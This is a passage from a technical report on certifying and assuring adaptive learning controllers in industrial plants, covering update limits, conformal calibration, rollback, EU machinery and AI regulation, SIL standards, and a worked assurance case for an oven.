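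Jang and colleagues came closest to a test on a process plant, in an experiment with a 30% mismatch between contract and operation. Regular recalibration cut the unsafe share of approved policies from 19.4% to 9.2%, which is still about twice the original figure. The experiment measured a response to drift, not how fast a detector would find it. Prinster and colleagues suggest statistical monitoring for the same purpose but report no trial of it on a controller.

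### Limits on the size of an update

Another approach lets the controller learn but limits how far it can move from a version that passed validation. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) calculates a range for every weight of a neural policy so that the policy still chooses a safe action in every state as long as all the weights stay within their ranges. After each training step, the algorithm moves any weight that has left its range back to the edge. This resembles projection in adaptive control.

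They tested it on Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. The agent learned one map and then trained on another with holes in different places. The results are averages over ten training runs.

| Training on the new map | Safe runs on the old map | Success on the new map |
|---|---|---|
| Without limits | 10% | 100% |
| With a penalty for changing important weights | 60% | 100% |
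| With certified ranges | 100% | 100% |

The oven has a similar problem when a learner adapts to fouling and loses the settings that were safe for a clean oven. Certified ranges would keep the oven safe after a cleaning, but the certificate covers only the clean oven, so it would not show that the controller is safe on the fouled one. The method also has to list every state in which some action is unsafe, which is possible for a grid of 16 squares but not for a plant with continuous temperatures and pressures.

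Prinster and colleagues limit the policy's behaviour instead of its weights. Their combined policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to

min(new probability, β × old probability)

In the earlier example, the old policy cut the power by 8 kW in 1% of cases and the new one would do so in 50%. With β = 5, the combined policy does so in about 9%. The algorithm starts with a very small β, which reproduces the old policy, and raises it until the reweighted risk estimate reaches the user's tolerance.

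In a test on designing molecular sequences, this limit kept the share of infeasible proposals under control, whereas the share exceeded 80% without it. The limit also slightly improved the final designs, but only at tolerances above 60%, which no plant would accept for unsafe commands. The guarantee holds only on average over all situations and requires that their distribution stay the same, so fouling would undermine it. Because the method compares probabilities, an engineer would also have to add some randomness to a PID controller before using it as the safe starting point.

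### Re-testing before each update

Engineers could instead test every new version before it takes over, but they then have to choose what to compare it with. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied this choice for diagnostic software. In its simulations, a new version could be up to 5 percentage points worse on one of two accuracy measures if it was better on the other.

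One simulated manufacturer submitted a series of versions, each 2.5 points worse than the one before on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, swapping the two measures each time. Each version is acceptable compared with the one before, but every two updates lower both measures by 1.25 points, so twenty updates would lower each by 12.5 points. Accuracy did decline in this way when the test compared each version only with the last approved one. Comparing each version with all earlier approved versions, under a fixed budget for wrong approvals, kept the decline under control.

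The stricter test slows improvement. In a simulation where the available improvements were large and real, its final versions were on average 4% behind those of the simpler test. The stricter test also failed when conditions changed so often that the ranking of the versions kept reversing. A factory whose oven fouls and is then cleaned would have this problem, because a gain of 4 works better than a gain of 1 before the cleaning but is unstable after it. The engineer would have to test each version under both conditions.

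Feng and colleagues studied prediction software, so their simulations contain no closed loop. For a controller, the test also has to cover the handover, because A and B would both pass a test that starts each one separately. Lademann and colleagues warn that if the plant itself has changed, engineers may have to revise the simulator and retrain the policy before they can test anything.

### Conformal methods under feedback

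Conformal calibration can also set a controller's safety margin while it operates. Engineers record the plant model's error in each of, say, 99 runs and use the 90th smallest error as the margin. If the next run is exchangeable with the others, its error exceeds the margin with a probability of at most 10%. But the margin changes the controller and therefore the states the plant reaches, and the model may be less accurate in those states. According to *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), every policy update violates exchangeability.

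Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, give an example in which this is fatal. The plant has to keep x at or above zero and obeys

dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u

but the model has the wrong sign and predicts dx/dt = u. The old controller always sends u = −0.3, so x rises and every run is safe. The model's error in these runs gives a margin of about 1.34. A safety filter with this margin sends a positive u to push x away from the limit, and on the real plant that pushes x towards it. Every run that starts between 0 and 1 becomes unsafe within 0.63 time units. Few engineers would get the sign wrong, but the example proves that good calibration data from a safe controller are no guarantee for the next one.

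Their remedy adds an allowance for the change of controller:

new margin ≥ measured error limit + κ·|new margin − old margin|

κ is the most the model's error can change for each unit of change in the margin. If the old margin is 3 °C, the latest runs give an error limit of 2 °C and κ is 0.3, the margin may fall to 2.23 °C but not to 2 °C, because lowering the margin can itself change the error. When κ is below one third, the margin settles close to its ideal value.

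In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the margin was supposed to cover the model's error in at least 90% of runs:

| Method | Runs in which the margin covered the error |
|---|---|
| Calibrate once | 66.8% |
| Recalibrate after each update, no allowance | 87.2% |
| Recalibrate with the allowance | 99.8% |

The calibration failed without the allowance, but no run hit an obstacle with any of the three methods, so the experiment does not show that the failure led to anything dangerous. Calibrating once worked well on a simulated pendulum.

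The method suits plants that update the controller between runs, because the controller has to stay fixed while engineers collect data. The maze example needed 200 runs per update, which would take more than eight days in an oven with hour-long batches. The calculated κ can also grow exponentially with run length, so the allowance may be far too large for a furnace that operates for months.

### Rollback

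If an update goes wrong despite all this, the plant can return to an earlier version, but a badly chosen rule for switching versions can itself cause the failure. Suppose a supervisor watches the two-zone oven and changes version whenever the overall deviation grows. The oven starts at x = 0 and y = 1 under A. The deviation grows in the first step, so the supervisor switches to B. It grows again, so the supervisor returns to A. The result is the unstable alternation in the table, although A alone would have brought the deviation below its starting value by the fifth step. Requiring each version to run for at least five steps prevents this, but it also keeps a truly bad version in control for that long.

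The formal guarantees tend to depend on having a good version to return to. *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) proves long-run safety only for a policy that can revert to behaviour with a lower error rate after making enough errors. In Lademann and colleagues' factory, the fallback is the rule-based controller, which takes over when the temperature of a buffer tank leaves its limits. The learned policy resumes once the temperature is back in range. This works because the older rules can still run the same network. None of these studies reports an experiment in which a rollback repaired a harmful update that a learning controller made during production, so it is unknown how much time and product a plant would lose.

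## Can a controller that changes itself be certified?

The draft Annex 22 for medicine factories would bar controllers that learn during use from critical applications. But European machinery law lets a machine change itself after it has been assessed if the manufacturer planned for the change and made sure that it cannot create a hazard.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. It covers most powered equipment with moving parts, including machines that a company builds for its own use. It would probably cover an oven with a conveyor. The regulation mainly protects people, so scorched product matters only if it can start a fire or cause some other danger.

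Some products need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether they meet EU requirements. A learning system needs this approval if both of these are true:

- It has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".
- It ensures a safety function, which means that it carries out a protective measure whose failure could increase a risk.

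The rule applies to safety components sold separately and to systems inside a machine. In the second case, the notified body assesses only the system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). According to the regulation's preamble, the rule is needed because self-evolving systems depend on data, are opaque and act autonomously, which might make harm considerably more likely and more severe.

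An ordinary production controller beneath independent interlocks does not meet the second condition, even if it learns at every step. It holds the temperature, while the interlock provides the protection. The regulation's general requirements for control systems still apply to it, but the manufacturer can usually assess the machine without a notified body. (Some machines, such as hand-loaded presses and plastics-moulding machines, have stricter rules whether or not they learn.)

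This changes if the manufacturer relies on the learning system to protect people:

| System | Does learning make a notified body necessary? |
|---|---|
| Adaptive temperature controller beneath an independent interlock | No |
| Safety filter that protects people and updates its model from live data | Yes |
| The same filter, trained once and then frozen | Disputed |
| Interlock with fixed, hand-written logic | No |

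Engineers who put a safety layer around a learner therefore have both a legal and a mathematical reason to keep that layer fixed.

### Does a frozen network count as self-evolving?

The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, interprets the term broadly, to include neural networks that engineers train before installation and then freeze. In its view, the risk comes from learned behaviour, regardless of when the learning took place. The preamble exempts software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes certain programmed functions. A frozen network cannot learn in operation, but engineers did not program its behaviour explicitly. A narrower reading that excludes frozen networks seems closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", since a frozen network changes only when engineers change it.

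Official guidance has not settled the question. In April 2026, the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026) mentioned a "wide variety of positions" on AI-powered safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of the official guide on 5 November 2026, but that the drafters had not agreed on the AI text. The minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026) confirm that the guide will not be binding.

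The dispute makes little difference to most production controllers because, under either reading, the rule excludes controllers that do not ensure a safety function. It matters for learned protective systems, such as a camera that stops a machine when it detects a person.

### Planning for change

Under the European Union regulation, a manufacturer has to assess the foreseeable hazards of a self-evolving machine's intended evolution before selling it. According to the regulation's preamble, the assessment should also cover planned software updates. The regulation does not ban learning during production, but it prohibits changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazardous situation, including changes made during a learning phase.

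Self-evolving machines that operate with some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. If software ensures a safety function in such a machine, the manufacturer must enable recording of the data behind the software's safety decisions and keep each record for a year. Each version of the safety software must stay in a log for five years after it is uploaded.

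For an adaptive controller, the most practical approach is to assess a range of settings instead of a single version. Suppose the oven's learner may choose any gain K from 1.4 to 3. For every b between 0.2 and 0.5, a − bK then lies between −0.6 and 0.62. If the oven is within 8 °C of its target, the next error is at most

0.62 × 8 + 3 = 7.96 °C

even if K changes every minute. An assessor who has checked this calculation and the program that enforces the range does not need to see every value of K.

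A change that the manufacturer did not plan counts as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs certain new protective measures, such as a guard that requires changes to the existing safety controls. Whoever makes the change then takes on the manufacturer's duties and must reassess the affected machine. A plant that adds a learning algorithm to an old press could take on these duties. A planned change of K from 1.8 to 2 would not be a substantial modification.

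### What changed in July 2026

Originally, safety systems that learn would have had to comply with both the Machinery Regulation and the high-risk rules of the EU's AI Act when used in machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, ended most of this overlap. The AI Act's detailed requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, which the European Parliament or the Council can block.

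The delegated act must apply by 2 August 2028. It must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to show that they comply.

These requirements will cover only high-risk systems. The AI has to be a safety component or itself a regulated product, and the product has to belong to a category that requires third-party assessment. The amended wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

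The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which predate the change, classify software that improves combustion in a household gas appliance as a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or release carbon monoxide, even though the software has no safety purpose. They do not classify software that only schedules the heating as a safety component.

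An oven controller can therefore be a safety component without being high-risk. A UK government memorandum, included in the Northern Ireland Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), states that machines outside the regulation's list of special categories are not high-risk under this rule. The list omits ordinary ovens but includes hand-loaded injection-moulding machines, so an adaptive controller on one of those machines could be high-risk if its failure could injure the operator. An independent interlock that stops the machine whatever the controller does would be a strong argument that a controller failure could not cause injury.

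### Simplification or a gap in protection?

Supporters of the change want manufacturers to deal with one set of rules instead of two. According to the UK memorandum, businesses were mainly concerned about the complexity of complying with both laws, and few current machines are likely to meet the high-risk threshold. EUROGIP, a French organisation that works on occupational risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but that the result depends on the delegated act.

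The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) argues in Social Europe that the change leaves workers waiting until 2028 for protections when nobody yet knows what they will contain. It points out that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplication, and that standards cannot create a protection that is missing from the law. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a pedestrian and leaves no record of why.

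The same regulation also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for other regulated products to 2 August 2028, so the delay is less of a difference than it may appear. The Machinery Regulation already restricts learning and requires some records, so ETUC's claim that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations is too strong. But the forklift example exposes two weaknesses. If the forklift uses a frozen network, the duty to keep records may depend on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". Even if the records exist, the Machinery Regulation gives access only to national authorities that request them to check compliance, not to the driver or a safety representative. ETUC is right that the quality of protection now depends on a text that the Commission still has to adopt.

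### Functional-safety standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. Its general standard is IEC 61508, which IEC 61511 adapts to process plants. Both use safety integrity levels (SILs), which set targets for how rarely a safety function may fail. The targets differ between functions that work continuously or often and functions that have to act at most about once a year. The last column shows how long a function would have to run without a dangerous failure to demonstrate, from operating experience alone, that it meets the hourly target.

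| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, below | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free years for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 34,200 |

No one waits that long, so engineers estimate hardware failures from data on the components and control software faults through strict rules for design, testing and changes. Online learning is hard to fit within these rules. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI-based fault correction and dynamic reconfiguration, in which software rearranges itself while running, at SIL 2 and above. Engineers also have to analyse the effect of each change to a safety function before making it, then repeat the affected tests. This is feasible for online updates only if the assessment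 covers all of them in advance.

For ordinary controllers, IEC 61511 instead requires enough separation between the control system and the safety system that a fault in one does not disable the other. Unless the control system itself meets the standard, designers must assume that it fails dangerously at least once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. A production controller can therefore learn, but designers can count on it for little risk reduction in the safety calculation.

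ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, applies functional safety to AI. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance rather than requirements. It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI outside the function that can still affect it indirectly, for example by triggering it more often. The adapting oven controller is in the second group. ISO and IEC have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to turn the guidance into requirements.

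### What four years without a failure can prove

If dangerous failures occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in T hours is

e^(−λT)

If a controller fails at a constant rate λ, the probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that λ is below one in a million per hour, an engineer needs about 3 million failure-free hours, or 342 years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to about 541 years.

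Four years of operation without a failure, or about 35,000 hours, shows only that the failure rate is below 3/35,000, or about 9 in 100,000 per hour. The ENEOS column's record is about that long, so even if a single version of the controller had run throughout, this upper limit would be more than 80 times the one-in-a-million target. The column may well be much safer than that, but its operating record is too short to show it.

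Pooling data from many plants helps if the controllers are identical. A hundred ovens with the same frozen controller run for a combined 3 million hours in less than three and a half years. But if each oven learns separately, the controllers' settings soon diverge, and one oven's safe record is weaker evidence that the others are safe.

An update resets the count if it may have changed λ, as a move from K = 1 to K = 4 would on the clean oven. But if the learner always keeps K between 1.4 and 3, an engineer can treat the learning program and its range as one unchanging system and keep counting. This is reasonable if the learner has already run through several cycles of fouling and cleaning, but much less convincing if it is about to enter new conditions.

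### Why the safety claim rests on the interlock

An interlock is easier to assess because it is simple, rarely changes and uses components with known failure rates. Engineers can also trip it deliberately to see whether it works. Suppose undetected dangerous faults occur in the interlock at a rate of one in a million per hour, and engineers test it once a year. A fault that occurs between tests remains for half a year on average, so the probability that the interlock is broken when the oven needs it is

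0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

or about 1 in 230. This is within the SIL 2 range for functions that rarely have to act.

Now combine this with the four-year record. In the worst case that the record allows, the controller fails dangerously 0.75 times a year. The interlock misses 0.44% of those failures, which leaves

0.75 × 0.0044 = 0.0033 accidents a year

or one in about 300 years. The same four years of data, which could not support a strong claim about the controller alone, are enough for a fairly strong claim about the whole system.

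The interlock also limits the accident rate if an update makes the controller much worse. If the controller needs the interlock every week, a fault in the interlock leads to an accident before the yearly test can find it. The accident rate then approaches the interlock's own failure rate of one in a million per hour, or one accident in 114 years. That is nearly three times the previous rate, but making the controller even worse would barely increase it.

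This calculation is valid only if the controller and the interlock fail independently. If they share a thermometer that reads too low, the controller overheats the oven and the interlock does not trip. Frequent trips can also wear out the interlock's relays and raise its failure rate.

### An assurance case for the oven

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It connects each claim to its evidence and to the assumptions behind that evidence. For a controller that adapts, it should also state how the plant will detect a failed assumption and what happens then.

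Suppose the oven's product can catch fire at 260 °C. An interlock with its own thermometer checks the oven every minute and cuts the power at 220 °C. A fouled oven needs 90 kW to stay at 200 °C, so the plant has installed a 100 kW heater. A clean oven needs only 36 kW, so a faulty controller could give it 64 kW too much. If the oven is just below 220 °C when that happens, the error a minute later is at most

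0.9 × 20 + 0.5 × 64 + 3 = 53 °C

The oven therefore reaches at most 253 °C before the interlock cuts the power. The learner's gain does not appear in this calculation.

The learner may choose K between 1.4 and 3, and the fallback controller uses K = 2.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Live check | Response if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays below 260 °C whatever the controller commands | Worst-case calculation, 253 °C | b is at most 0.5, heater power at most 100 kW and disturbances at most 3 °C a minute | Compare each temperature change with the largest one that the model allows | Cut the power and recalculate the trip temperature |
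| The interlock fails in fewer than 1 in 200 demands | Component data and yearly trip tests | The data fit this plant, and the controller and interlock share no critical parts | Compare the two thermometers and count the trips | Stop the oven if the readings differ by more than 5 °C, and investigate every trip |
| The product stays at or below 208 °C while the controller learns | Proof for every K from 1.4 to 3 | b is between 0.2 and 0.5, disturbances are at most 3 °C a minute, and there is no extra delay | Compare each reading with the range that a fixed model allows | Switch to the fallback and inspect the batch |
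| K never leaves its range | Code review and tests | The learner cannot alter the program that enforces the range | A separate program reads K every minute | Switch to the fallback |
| Learning improves control | Trial against a fixed gain of 2 | Future fouling resembles fouling in the trial | Run the fixed gain for one week in every ten and compare errors | Freeze K at 2 |

Anyone can check the mathematics behind the 253 °C figure and the proof for K, but most entries in the assumption column are matters of judgement. Records of past fouling can support the range for b, but a new heating element might raise b above 0.5. Records cannot rule out someone leaving the door open long enough to disturb the oven by more than 3 °C in a minute. An engineer also has to judge from experience whether the component data fit this plant and whether the controller and interlock are independent.

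The live checks can miss a broken assumption while the heater corrections are small. If b rises to 0.55, a correction of 1 kW changes the temperature by only 0.05 °C more than the model allows for, so the first large correction may scorch the batch before the checks detect the problem. The fire claim has a larger margin, because it holds until b reaches 0.57.

In the fouled oven, replacing the fixed gain of 2 with the learner's best permitted gain, K = 3, reduces the ultimate bound from 6 °C to 4.3 °C. The plant's managers have to judge whether that improvement is worth having to keep checking two extra claims about the learner. They also have to judge whether one accident in 300 years is rare enough, which depends on how many people work near the oven and how badly a fire could hurt them.
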